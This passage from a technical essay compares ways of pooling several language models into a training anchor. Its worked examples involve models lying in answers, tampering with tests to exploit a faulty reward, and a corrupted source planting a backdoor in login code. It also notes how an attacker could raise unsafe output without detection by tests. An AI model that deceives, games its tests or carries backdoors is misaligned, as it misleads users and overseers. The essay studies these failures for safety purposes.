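Geometric pooling also fails when there are only two outcomes. If source $k$ gives one outcome probability $x_k$ and the pool gives it $q$, the source's gain is $(q-x_k)\log\frac{x_k}{1-x_k}$. The pool's $q$ lies between the lowest and highest $x_k$, so the lowest source avoids a loss only if its $x_k$ is at least one half, and the highest only if its $x_k$ is at most one half. Both conditions cannot hold when the two sources differ, so at least one of them takes a loss.

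With three or more outcomes, all the sources can gain from a geometric pool. In the example with the stock refusal, the pool gives the refusal a probability of 0.9375 and each harmful answer 0.031, and each source's expected log-score rises by 0.040 nats. But Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that for some sets of sources, no choice of positive weights benefits them all.

The sources' gains and losses don't depend on which responses are dangerous. In that example, the risk falls and both sources gain 0.040 nats. If the shared response were a dangerous instruction and the two disputed ones were refusals, each source would still gain 0.040 nats, but the risk would rise from 90% to 93.75%. In the A/B/U example, each source loses 1.98 nats under the linear pool and 1.96 under the geometric pool, although the geometric pool has 3.5 times the risk.

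Gain in log-score is therefore not an alignment property, because it measures whether the pool concentrates on responses to which each source already assigns high probability. A source would gain most from a pool that always gave that source's most probable response, however bad or repetitive. A source can also gain while one of its components loses, as Lee, Kondor and Ngo show for a source that is itself a geometric pool of several components.

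Their paper does draw a conclusion about alignment, by treating a single model as a geometric pool of personas. If a developer raises the weight of a benevolent persona, does not reduce the weight of similar ones, and keeps the overall distribution almost fixed, the weight of some opposed persona must rise. This follows mostly from the pool's log-probabilities being weighted sums, in which a large change in one term needs another to cancel it. They also prove that, for small changes, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone. They call this a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such personas in any particular model.

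### Two lies in one response

Wheeler considers a second principle, the Preservation of Irrelevant Evidence, to be as necessary as staying within the range. In probability, one event is irrelevant to another when the two are independent.

Suppose a prompt asks two factual questions. Source 1 lies in each answer with probability 0.5 and source 2 with probability 0.01. In both sources, whether the first answer is a lie has no bearing on the second. With equal weights, and treating honest and dishonest answers as the only outcomes, the pools are:

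| Rule | Chance of a lie in one answer | Chance of a second lie after a first | Chance of two lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.255 | 0.490 | 0.125 |
| Geometric | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.0083 |
| Harmonic | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |

Under the linear pool, a lie is strong evidence that source 1 is generating the answers. Source 1's weight rises from one half to 98%, so the chance of another lie nearly doubles. Under the harmonic and minimum pools, a first lie makes a second less likely. Only the geometric pool leaves the answers independent.

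The dependence reduces the training penalty for repeated lying. A model that always lies in the first answer and otherwise follows the linear anchor incurs a penalty of 1.37 nats, and lying in the second answer as well adds only 0.71. Under the geometric anchor, each lie adds 2.39 nats.

The size of the effect depends on how much the sources differ. If two events are independent in every source, their covariance in the linear pool is the weighted covariance of the sources' rates. With two equally weighted sources, this is a quarter of the product of the two differences in rates, or 0.060 here. Pennock and Wellman give a milder example, in which one source assigns two events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other assigns them 0.8 and 0.6. In the linear pool, the probability that both events occur is 0.365, while independence would require 0.3575. They trace the observation that averaging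 can hide a shared independence back to Yule in 1903.

The proof that the geometric pool avoids this takes one line. Let $u$ be the first answer and $v$ the second, and suppose $p_k(u,v)=a_k(u)\,b_k(v)$ for every source. Then

$$\prod_k p_k(u,v)^{w_k}=\Big(\prod_k a_k(u)^{w_k}\Big)\Big(\prod_k b_k(v)^{w_k}\Big).$$

Summing over all pairs of answers shows that $F$ is also a product, with one factor for each answer. So $g(u,v)$ is the geometric pool for the first answer times the geometric pool for the second. Koliander and colleagues call this property factorisation preservation. Of the power means, only the geometric mean has this property for sources in general, because no other turns products into products.

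Real models are never exactly independent, since each one generates its second answer conditioned on its first. But if the dependence is weak in every source, it stays weak in the geometric pool. When the only outcomes are the four combinations of honest and dishonest answers, the geometric pool's log odds ratio, a standard measure of dependence, is the weighted average of the sources' log odds ratios. In contrast, the linear pool of the two sources above has an odds ratio of 4.6, although both sources have a ratio of exactly 1, which means independence.

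The linear pool's dependence has one advantage, because good behaviour also clusters. After five honest answers in a row, the chance that the next is a lie falls to 2.6% under the linear pool but stays at 9.1% under the geometric pool. Someone monitoring a model that behaved like the linear pool could therefore use its early answers to help predict later ones.

### Why no rule keeps every independence

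The factorisation proof covers responses that split completely into two parts. None of these rules satisfies the full axiom, which applies to every pair of events.

Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, prove that it is incompatible with outcome-by-outcome pooling. If the pooled probability of each of three or more outcomes depends only on the sources' probabilities for that outcome, and the pool preserves shared zeros, it must be a weighted average. Now let one source, with weight $w$, give three outcomes probabilities 0, ½ and ½, and let all the others give ½, ½ and 0. In every source, "the first or second" is independent of "the second or third". In the pool these events have probabilities $1-w/2$ and $(1+w)/2$, and both occur together with probability ½. Independence requires

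$$\Big(1-\frac w2\Big)\frac{1+w}{2}=\frac12,$$

whose only solutions are $w=0$ and $w=1$. The same argument applies to every source, so one source must have all the weight.

Their other example has four outcomes, all with nonzero probability. One source gives them probabilities of 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and the rest give 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. Again, a weighted average keeps the two events independent only if one distribution has all the weight. The equal-weight geometric pool of these two distributions gives every outcome a probability of ¼, so the events stay independent.

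Rules that rescale can therefore do better, but only when there are few outcomes. Wagner's *Aggregating subjective probabilities* (1984) reports joint work with Genest on pools that are proportional to some function of the sources' probabilities for each outcome. With four outcomes, many such rules preserve independence. With five or more, the only rules that do so either copy one source or impose a fixed distribution regardless of the sources, as an anchor that always gave the same refusal would.

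With a fifth outcome, the geometric pool can break independence that the sources share. Two events divide the outcomes into four groups: both, neither, or just one of the two. With four outcomes, each group has one member and the factorisation proof applies. A fifth outcome has to share a group, and the result then depends on how much the sources' distributions overlap within that group. Suppose both sources lie in each of two answers with probability 0.5, independently, and sometimes add a retraction after two lies. After two lies, source 1 retracts 99% of the time and source 2 retracts 1% of the time. Because these retraction rates differ so much, the geometric pool makes double lies rarer. The chance of a lie in each answer falls to 0.37, and the chance of a second lie after a first is 0.17, so the pool preserves neither the sources' shared lie rate nor the independence.

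Pennock and Wellman find this pattern whenever a third event depends on two independent ones. They also prove that the conflict remains when the axiom is restricted to a model's basic events. No rule that scores outcomes separately, respects unanimity and draws on more than one source can preserve all independences among those events. The geometric pool does preserve the ones they call Markov independencies. For example, if the third answer depends on the first only through the second in every source, the same is true in the pool.

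Lehrer and Wagner respond to their theorem by giving up independence preservation. They argue that in a horse race, someone's probabilities may happen to make "*a* or *b* wins" independent of "*b* or *c* wins", but nobody would care about this or want a group to preserve it. They conclude that a pool's failure to do so is "nothing to get excited about". Their argument is persuasive for arbitrary sets of responses. But they concede in a footnote that repeated trials are different, because a prior judgement of independence matters in that case and averaging can produce "puzzling anomalies". A series of answers from one model resembles repeated trials more than a horse race.

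A developer might therefore protect only the independences that matter. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, looks for ways to preserve significant independences among the particular distributions being pooled, rather than for a rule that works for all possible sources. In the two-lies example, the simplest way would be to average the sources' lie rates separately for each answer. The chance of a lie is then 0.255 in each answer, and whether the first answer was a lie doesn't change the chance for the second.

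However, pooling in parts can give inconsistent results when the parts depend on each other. In an example by Pennock and Wellman, averaging the probability of one event and then the conditional probability of another gives the pair a probability of 0.30. Taking the same two events in the opposite order gives 0.333, and averaging the whole distributions gives 0.36. They prove that every rule that works part by part has this problem, unless it violates unanimity or always copies one source. Averaging next-token probabilities with fixed weights is the same procedure on a finer scale, and it made a quarter of responses apologise and then comply.

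### Rates against independence

Eventwise independence, which only the linear pool has, conflicts with independence preservation, so a developer who uses more than one source has to give up one of the two properties. Eventwise independence is itself open to dispute, because it makes a group's judgement on one issue ignore its members' judgements on other issues that seem relevant. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) raises this concern and answers that the condition helps to protect against manipulation.

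The A/B/U example illustrates that protection. Suppose source 2 begins as a copy of source 1, so every pool has a risk of 10%. An attacker then retrains source 2 to prefer B to A and leaves U alone. A test still finds that 10% of source 2's responses are unsafe, and the response it now prefers is harmless, but the geometric pool's risk has risen to 35%. Under the linear pool, the attacker can raise the risk only by raising source 2's own rate of unsafe responses, which a test could detect. The protection is partial because, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* points out, averaging violates a companion condition: a member who moves to the group's current value still shifts the average.

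Preserving independence matters less than it appears from the two-lies table. The linear pool produces two lies 15 times as often as the geometric pool, but its higher lie rate accounts for a factor of 7.8 and the dependence for only 1.9. The dependence also arises only within a single response, because each prompt has its own anchor distribution, which makes answers to separate prompts independent under every rule.

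Dependence matters more when one response contains many decisions, as in a long session by an AI agent. With ten answers instead of two, the linear pool is 420 times as likely to produce ten lies in a row as it would be if the answers were independent and the lie rate were the same. Yet it also has a higher chance of ten honest answers than the geometric pool, 45% against 38%. A developer who fears sustained deception has good reason to want the factorisation property, but the linear pool's control over rates matters more to one who fears even a single unsafe response.

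## Whether pooling and updating can be done in either order

A developer with several source models can pool them into one anchor and train against it, or train each source on the reward and pool the results. Under most pooling rules, the two orders produce different final models, even with the same sources, weights and reward.

### Training as a Bayesian update

Training under the usual penalty is a form of Bayesian updating. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the anchor as the prior and $\exp(\gamma r)$ as the evidence, which makes the ideal trained model $\pi^*$ the posterior. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ and rearranging gives

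$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac1\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|a)=\frac1\gamma\Big[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)\Big].$$

Because $\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, maximising the penalised reward is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to the posterior.

In these terms, a ban on swearing is evidence that multiplies the probability of every response containing a curse word by 0 and of every other response by 1. Training on one reward, then using the resulting model as the anchor for training on another, is the same as training once on their sum. Two rounds on the same reward therefore count the evidence twice, as if $\gamma$ had doubled. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, which amounts to dropping the penalty, the model gives only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward perfectly captured what people want.

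However, Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls the exponential factor a pseudo-likelihood. An ordinary likelihood is the probability of an observation under each hypothesis. Here the evidence comes from scores that a reward model produces and a $\gamma$ that the developer chooses, not from an observation. If the scores are wrong, ideal training is a correct update on false evidence. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in some RLHF experiments.

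### A reward hack, pooled before and after training

Suppose two equally weighted sources face a programming task. One has a 0.20 probability of tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem, and the other has a 0.01 probability. The reward model wrongly scores this hack as a good solution. Its $\gamma r$ is about 3.0 higher than an honest attempt's, so updating multiplies its weight relative to an honest attempt by 20.

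If the developer pools first, the linear pool gives the hack a probability of 0.105. Training raises this to $2.1/(2.1+0.895)$, or 70%. If the developer trains first, the sources hack 83% and 17% of the time, and the linear pool averages these to 50%. The geometric pool gives 50% in both orders.

| Rule | Hack rate of the anchor | Pool, then train | Train, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.5% | 70% | 50% |
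| Geometric | 4.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmonic | 2.1% | 30% | 50% |
| Minimum, rescaled | 1.2% | 20% | 50% |

The last column is the same for every rule because the two trained sources happen to be almost mirror images, and any rule that weights mirror images equally gives an even split.

To see where the difference comes from, write $\ell(y)=\exp(\gamma r(y))$ and let $c_k=\sum_y p_k(y)\,\ell(y)$ be the constant that rescales source $k$ after training. The trained source is $p_k'(y)=p_k(y)\,\ell(y)/c_k$. Replacing $p_k(y)\,\ell(y)$ with $c_k\,p_k'(y)$ in the power mean gives

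$$\ell(y)\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)^\tau\Big)^{1/\tau}=\Big(\sum_k w_k\,c_k^{\tau}\,p_k'(y)^\tau\Big)^{1/\tau}.$$

Pooling first is therefore the same as training first and then pooling with each weight $w_k$ multiplied by $c_k^\tau$.

For the linear pool, $\tau=1$, and updating scales each source's weight in proportion to $c_k$. In the example, $c_1=4.8$ and $c_2=1.19$, so the weights move from 50:50 to 80:20. The constant $c_k$ is the average of $\exp(\gamma r)$ over the source's own responses, so it is largest for the source that most easily gets a high score. When the reward is a faulty proxy, that can be the source most prone to exploiting the fault. Fan describes approximating the posterior by fine-tuning on responses drawn from the anchor, each weighted by $\exp(\gamma r)$. With a linear anchor, each source in the example generates half of the responses, but the first source's responses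 carry 80% of the total weight.

For the geometric pool, $\tau=0$ and the weights do not change. The constants $c_k$ combine into a single factor, $\prod_k c_k^{-w_k}$, which is the same for every response and cancels when the pool is normalized. For the harmonic pool, $\tau=-1$, so pooling before updating shifts weight away from the source that scores best, to 20:80.

The minimum has no weights, but the constants cause a similar problem. Before training, the second source sets a low limit on the hack. After training, the first source gives the honest attempt only 17%, so it limits the honest attempt as much as the second source limits the hack. A developer who wants the minimum pool's caution should therefore pool before training. Running consensus sampling on several trained models also puts training first. With $s=1$ and one sampling attempt, consensus sampling would return the hack 17%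 of the time in this example and abstain 66% of the time.

With an odd number of sources and only two outcomes, the median gives the same result in either order, because it copies the middle source and training does not change how the sources rank. With three outcomes, the results can differ. Suppose the outcomes are the hack and two honest solutions, A and B. Source 1 gives the hack, A and B probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. Source 2 gives 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69, and source 3 gives 0.01, 0.69 and 0.30. Pooling first leads to the hack 20% of the time, and training first leads to it 25% of the time. The results differ because source 1 supplies the median for both honest solutions before training, but afterwards it gives them less probability than either of the other sources does.

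Genest's characterisation theorem implies that no choice of weights would rescue these rules in general, unless one source got all the weight.

#### Different rewards and different penalties

The sources may also come from teams that used different rewards. Koliander and colleagues define an axiom for this case, generalized Bayesianity, which requires that pooling the separately updated sources give the same result as updating the original pool on some combined evidence. The combined evidence may depend on the individual updates but not on the sources. The geometric pool satisfies this axiom too. If source $k$ has trained on reward $r_k$, then

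$$\prod_k\big(p_k(y)\,e^{\gamma r_k(y)}\big)^{w_k}=\Big(\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}\Big)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_k w_k r_k(y)\Big),$$

so the result is the same as training the original geometric pool on the weighted average of the rewards. This is convenient if one team rewarded honesty and another rewarded helpfulness, but it also means that a safety reward used by only one of three equally weighted teams counts for a third of its strength.

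If all the teams used the same reward, the pool includes that reward once, at full strength. A developer who then trains on it again, using the pool as the reference, counts it twice. In the reward-hack example, counting it twice would raise the geometric pool's result from 50% to 95%.

These results depend on the reverse penalty. Under the forward penalty, the factor that multiplies each response's probability depends on the anchor as well as the reward, so training is not a Bayesian update. With the same reward advantage, the geometric pool gives a hack rate of 69% if the developer pools first and 71% if the developer trains first. The linear pool gives 72% and 71%, so in this example the order matters less for the linear pool than for the geometric pool.

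### Whether the order ought to matter

An advocate of the linear pool can reply that the weights should shift. If they are probabilities that each source is right, new evidence should change them, and $w_k c_k$ is the Bayesian revision. On this view, the mistake is to train first and then pool with the old weights. Someone who wants to train first could estimate each $c_k$ by averaging $\exp(\gamma r)$ over samples from the source and adjust the weights accordingly, though rare responses with very high rewards would make the estimate unreliable.

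The reply is convincing when the evidence is real. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, interviewed eight experts about the US steel industry, combined their distributions into one prior, and updated it on figures from the US Geological Survey and the World Steel Association. If such a prior is a linear pool, the update favours the experts whose opinions fit the figures, as it should. A reward is different because a source may score highly only because it is good at producing whatever the reward model overrates. A linear anchor gives that source more influence whether or not its score is deserved.

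Koliander and colleagues also describe a more general approach, in which whoever pools the distributions has an explicit statistical model of how each source's distribution depends on the truth. The result need not satisfy axioms about arbitrary likelihoods. This weakens the axiom as a test of rationality, since someone who knows how the sources arose should use that knowledge. But developers seldom have such knowledge about their language models, and without it, it helps to know that the order of pooling and updating will not change the result.

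A pooling rule can be update-consistent and still give an unsafe result. The geometric pool gives a 50% chance of tampering with the tests in either order, and a programmer that tampers that often is useless.

### Conditioning and summing as text is generated

The same issue arises within a single response. Once a language model has written a prefix $s$, only responses that begin with $s$ remain possible, so conditioning on the prefix is an update whose evidence is 1 for those responses and 0 for all others. Finding the probability of the next token requires a second operation, marginalisation, which adds up the probabilities of all responses that begin with $s$ followed by that token.

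Summing the linear pool over all responses that begin with a given prefix gives the weighted average of the sources' probabilities for that prefix. But conditioning on the prefix changes the weights, for the same reason that training does. The constant $c_k$ is now $p_k(s)$, the probability that source $k$ generates the prefix $s$, so a linear pool over whole responses needs new weights at every token.

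With the geometric pool, conditioning before pooling gives the same result as conditioning after. As Roche explains, eliminating some possibilities from every source leaves the pooled odds among the remaining ones unchanged. So, given the start of a response, the pooled distribution over ways to finish it is the geometric pool of the sources' distributions over those endings. But summing the probabilities of a group of responses before pooling can give a different result from summing them after, because the geometric pool's probability for the group also depends on how far the sources agree within it.

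No rule can satisfy eventwise independence and also give the same result in either order of pooling and updating, for all sources and all evidence, unless it always copies one source. Pennock and Wellman credit this theorem to a second paper that Genest published in 1984. When there are at least three outcomes, eventwise independence forces a weighted average, by the additivity argument given for the linear pool. A weighted average is unaffected by the order only if updating leaves the weights unchanged. The weights change whenever the $c_k$ differ, and if two sources with positive weight have different distributions, some evidence will make their $c_k$ differ and change the result. Koliander and colleagues prove that the conflict remains even if the pooling function may differ from event to event, so adding a fixed refusal to the linear pool would not avoid it.

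One could deny that respect for summing is a virtue. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the second possibility seriously, the man should give the other all the weight, even on residence. If he had heard only their opinions about residence, equal weights would have been sensible. A rule that gives the same answer in both cases ignores useful information. Similarly, a source model might refuse dangerous requests at a reasonable rate and write gibberish the rest of the time. A linear pool with fixed weights would count its refusal rate as much as any other source's. The example mainly supports choosing the weights after looking at everything the sources do. It does not help the geometric pool much,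 because that rule also uses fixed weights.

### Pooling token by token

For the geometric pool, it is possible to write down exactly what pooling next-token distributions leaves out. Let $v$ be a candidate next token and $u$ any way of finishing the response after it. Summing the geometric means over all $u$ gives

$$g(v\mid s)\;\propto\;\prod_k p_k(v\mid s)^{w_k}\cdot F(sv),\qquad F(sv)=\sum_u\prod_k p_k(u\mid sv)^{w_k}.$$

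The first factor is the token-level pool before rescaling. The second is the overlap of the sources over everything that could follow $v$, and it is at most 1. The response-level pool therefore gives less weight to tokens after which the sources would differ, while the token-level pool depends only on the sources' probabilities for the next token.

No text follows the last token, so the two pools are the same there. Pennock and Wellman use this fact to compute the geometric pool for networks of events, working from the last event back to the first. The method is efficient when each event depends directly on only a few others, but a token in a language model can depend on all the text before it.

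The A/B/U example, in which two sources agree on a 10% rate of unsafe responses but prefer different safe ones, shows how much the second factor can matter. Suppose the first token determines whether the response is U, and a later token separates A from B. The sources give the same probabilities for the first token, so the token-level pool gives U a probability of 10%. The response-level pool multiplies the 90% for a safe opening by an overlap of 0.21, because the sources disagree about what comes next, and leaves the 10% for U unchanged. After rescaling, U has a probability of 35%.

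Token-level pooling does not always protect a shared rate. If the first token instead separates A from the other two responses, and a later token separates B from U, the token-level pool gives U 40%. The sources give the three responses the same probabilities as before, and only the order in which the tokens distinguish them has changed. The response-level pool gives U 35% in both cases.

The geometric pool also loses its update-consistency when it is applied token by token. In the second arrangement, suppose training makes U ten times less likely relative to the other responses. Pooling the sources this way and then training gives U 6.3%, while training them first and then pooling gives 5.6%. The results differ because the trained sources' next-token probabilities already reflect later rewards, but the token-level rule combines them as if they concerned only the next token.

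#### What the physicist and author prompts show

The GPT-2 test with prompts about a favourite physicist and a favourite author shows the same difference in a real model. Only Chan and colleagues' whole-string scores correlated with results from the prompt that asked for both at once, since the token-by-token correlation of 0.090 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Let $f(s)=\sum_v\prod_k p_k(v\mid s)^{w_k}$ be the constant by which the token-level pool rescales after the prefix $s$. Multiplying along a response shows that its token-level probability is its response-level probability times

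$$\frac{F}{\prod_t f(s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$. Each point of disagreement has a small $f$, and dividing by it inflates every response that passes through that point. "A great guy" must have passed through smaller values of $f$ than "Carl Sagan", since the token-level product favoured it relative to the whole-string one.

The test exaggerates the problem for geometric pools because it used the plain product of the two distributions, without roots. The formula still applies, with each weight set to one, but $f$ is then small both where the prompts disagree and wherever many next words are plausible, such as after the opening "a". All 200 completions also came from a search guided by the token-level score, so they probably varied less on that score than ordinary completions would, which could have lowered its correlation. The test also covered only one pair of prompts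 on a small, old model. The mismatch follows from the algebra, but its size in current models could be quite different.

Chan and colleagues correct it with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that develops several partial responses in parallel. In the simplest version, the program extends each partial response with a token from the token-level pool and multiplies its weight by $f(s)$, the factor that rescaling had removed. From time to time, it discards low-weight responses and duplicates high-weight ones. With more partial responses, the results get closer to samples from the response-level pool. Chan and colleagues normally used ten, so their results are approximate.

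### Separate penalties and averaged logits

In training, the same factor decides whether two apparently equivalent penalties have the same effect. Suppose a developer penalises each token for its log-ratio to every source, with weights $w_k$. Let $q(\cdot\mid s)$ be the token-level geometric pool after the prefix $s$. Applying the lemma from *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* to a single token gives

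$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\log f(s).$$

For a whole response, the final term was a constant, $-\log F$, that training could not change. For a single token, the corresponding term, $-\log f(s)$, is constant only once the prefix is fixed. The model's earlier tokens determine which prefixes it reaches, so this term penalizes entering a state in which the sources disagree. Summing these terms over a response and adding them to the penalty toward the token-level pool gives the penalty toward the response-level pool, up to a constant.

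A developer might instead average the sources' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities, and use the resulting distribution as the anchor. This distribution is the token-level geometric pool, so the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q)$ without the charges.

In the first arrangement of the A/B/U example, separate penalties add a penalty of 1.56 nats for starting a safe answer and none for starting U. Averaged logits add no penalty for either, which is better in this case. The reverse is true when both sources open with "Sure" 10% of the time and otherwise give the same refusal, but after "Sure" one goes on to dangerous details 99% of the time and the other takes it back 99% of the time. Averaging the logits at each token then produces an anchor that gives dangerous details 5% of the time. Separate penalties add 1.61 nats for saying "Sure", and the anchor they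 imply gives dangerous details only 1.1% of the time. The added penalty is therefore useful when the sources disagree about what follows a risky opening, and harmful when they only have different ways of being helpful.

Whether the term $-\log f(s)$ has any effect also depends on how the software applies the penalty. If the program subtracts the penalty from the reward, a term late in the response counts against the earlier tokens that led to it. If the program computes the exact divergence at each token and adjusts only that token's probabilities, the term has no gradient, so it drops out. The separate penalties then have the same effect as averaging the logits.

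Gan and Zhu (2026), in *Complementing reinforcement learning with SFT through logit averaging*, drop the penalty. They average the logits of a fixed reference model with those of the model in training, generate responses from the result, and reward those responses. The averaging is again token by token, so it does not penalise disagreement. It also sets no lasting limit on the model, because the trainable logits can grow until they cancel the reference logits. Gan and Zhu suspect that the trainable part came to dominate after enough updates. Their method can help a model keep a useful format while it learns, but unlike a penalised anchor, it does not discourage the model in the long run from abandoning the reference model's behaviour.

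## Behaviours that only one source model favours

The choice of pooling rule matters most for a *lone behaviour*, an output that one source finds likely and the others find very unlikely. Suppose a user asks for a login function, and only three responses are possible. Response b contains a backdoor, while c and d are sound. Source 1, which an attacker has corrupted, gives b, c and d probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Source 2 gives them 0.001, 0.699 and 0.30, and source 3 gives them 0.001, 0.499 and 0.50. The table shows the pools with equal weights. The fifth column gives the reward advantage, multiplied by $\gamma$, that a faulty reward model would need to give b for b to make up half of the trained model's output. The last column gives the usual KL penalty for a model that copies source 1 exactly.

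| Rule | b | c | d | γ × reward advantage needed | Penalty for copying source 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.1% | 49.9% | 30.0% | 1.4 | 0.39 |
| Geometric | 1.16% | 64.9% | 34.0% | 4.4 | 2.01 |
| Harmonic | 0.23% | 69.2% | 30.6% | 6.1 | 2.97 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.25% | 74.8% | 24.9% | 6.0 | 2.92 |
| Median, rescaled | 0.12% | 62.4% | 37.5% | 6.7 | 3.35 |

Each further tenfold drop in b's probability under both of the other sources raises the advantage needed by about 1.5 nats under the geometric pool and about 2.3 nats under the remaining three rules. Under the linear pool, the advantage needed hardly changes.

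The minimum gives b slightly more than the harmonic pool does only because of rescaling. Before rescaling, it gives b less, 0.0010 against 0.0015. But the minimum also cuts c and d, so its values add up to only 0.40, and rescaling multiplies them all by 2.5. If it abstained instead of rescaling, b would stay at 0.1% and the user would get no answer 60% of the time. The median gives b the least because it is not affected by source 1's high value for b and still takes middling values for c and d.

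### The penalty for copying one source

The linear anchor's limit on the penalty for copying source $i$, $\log(1/w_i)$ nats, holds however long the response is, since the linear pool $m$ satisfies $m(y)\ge w_i p_i(y)$ for every response:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|m)=\sum_y p_i(y)\log\frac{p_i(y)}{m(y)}\;\le\;\sum_y p_i(y)\log\frac{1}{w_i}=\log\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

The penalty for copying one source is at most 1.10 nats with three equally weighted sources, 2.30 nats with ten, and 4.6 nats for a source with 1% of the weight. Cohen and colleagues' theorem about exploiting a Bayesian imitator relies on this bound.

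For the geometric pool $g$, the lemma in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the exact penalty. Setting the trained model equal to $p_i$ makes its divergence from source $i$ zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|g)=\sum_{k\ne i}w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\|p_k)+\log F.$$

In the example, the divergences of source 1, the corrupted source, from the other two sources are 3.47 and 3.52 nats, and $\log F$ is −0.32, which gives a penalty of 2.01 nats for copying it. The penalty for copying source 2 is only 0.012 nats. Under the linear anchor, the two penalties are much closer, at 0.39 nats for source 1 and 0.23 for source 2.

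The gap between the two penalties widens with length. Suppose the task requires ten such functions, and each source writes them independently with the probabilities above. The divergences and $\log F$ all grow tenfold, so the penalty for copying source 1 is 20.1 nats under the geometric anchor and still at most 1.10 under the linear one. If the faulty reward gives source 1's code an average advantage of 0.2 per function, again after multiplying by $\gamma$, the advantage over ten functions is 2 nats, which exceeds the linear penalty but is only about a tenth of the geometric one. However, the geometric penalty also grows this way for harmless habits, such as an unusual but sound coding style.

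The linear bound holds only when the models are pooled over whole responses. Chan and colleagues describe averaging next-token probabilities as the standard approach in earlier work. With fixed weights, that method has a separate bound of $\log(1/w_i)$ for each token. If each function in the example were a single token, the total penalty for copying source 1 would be 3.9 nats over the ten functions.

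### When the lone behaviour is the good one

Now suppose that the user asks for a summary of a paper that does not exist. In response b, the model admits that it cannot find the paper, which only source 1 has learned to do. Responses c and d are invented summaries. The table is unchanged, but a low probability for b is now a failure. Source 1 gives this honest response 60% of the time, the linear anchor 20% and the geometric anchor 1.2%. A reward model that correctly prefers honesty must supply an advantage of 4.4 under the geometric anchor, compared with 1.4 under the linear one.

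This case could be common, because a new safety behaviour usually starts in one model. If a developer teaches its latest model to refuse a newly discovered kind of attack and then pools it with two older models, only the latest model favours the refusal, so any rule that requires consensus will treat it like the backdoor.

Kalai and colleagues accept that restricting output to what several models could have produced may discard unique or better responses. They argue that this loss is inherent, since "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one". They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards body NIST adopted when it looked like the most elegant option. A National Security Agency backdoor in it later came to light. An inspector who sees only the output may be unable to tell whether a lone model's behaviour is better or malicious.

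However, there is evidence that useful knowledge is often spread unevenly across models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 15 data sets. The strong models improved more when the two models in a pair made different mistakes, which suggests that the weaker model's answers contained knowledge the stronger one lacked. A pool that keeps only what both models favour would lose much of that knowledge.

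A benchmark of Colombian law seems to show the loss directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 random guesses on a question with four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The comparison with the best single model is stronger evidence, because the majority outvoted a source that was right more often.

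*AVSD* (2026) uses one model as three teachers. One is given the full solution to a mathematics problem, one is given part of it, and one is given only the final answer. A token that only one teacher favours may belong to a valid line of reasoning, or it may only reflect information the student lacks. The method tries to keep the first kind of signal and drop the second. It starts from the geometric pool of the teachers and adds part of the difference between the linear and geometric pools, adding more when the teachers agree on whether the student should raise or lower a token's probability. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, this beat the geometric pool alone by 1.4 percentage points and the linear pool alone by 1.7, averaged over three mathematics competitions.

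Those results favour a compromise, but the compromise would not preserve the honest admission. If the student gives b a probability of 1%, source 1 would raise it 60-fold and the other two would lower it tenfold. The formula in *AVSD* would then add back only 0.3% of the difference between the pools. The method strengthens a behaviour that one source favours more than the others do, but if the others oppose the behaviour, its probability stays close to what the geometric pool gave it.

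Part of the dispute is about which failures a developer would notice. A developer can test whether a model has stopped admitting ignorance by asking it about a hundred papers that do not exist, but finding a planted backdoor requires knowing what to look for. This difference favours consensus rules when the developer can list the good behaviours to keep. The argument is weaker for good behaviours that nobody thought to list, because their loss could also go unnoticed.

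### Bringing a lost behaviour back

The simplest remedy is to weight the sources unequally, though the minimum pool has no weights to change. Source 1 needs about 75% of the weight for the geometric pool to give the honest admission the same 20% as the equal-weight linear pool does. The anchor then follows source 1 more closely on everything else too, including any flaws it has.

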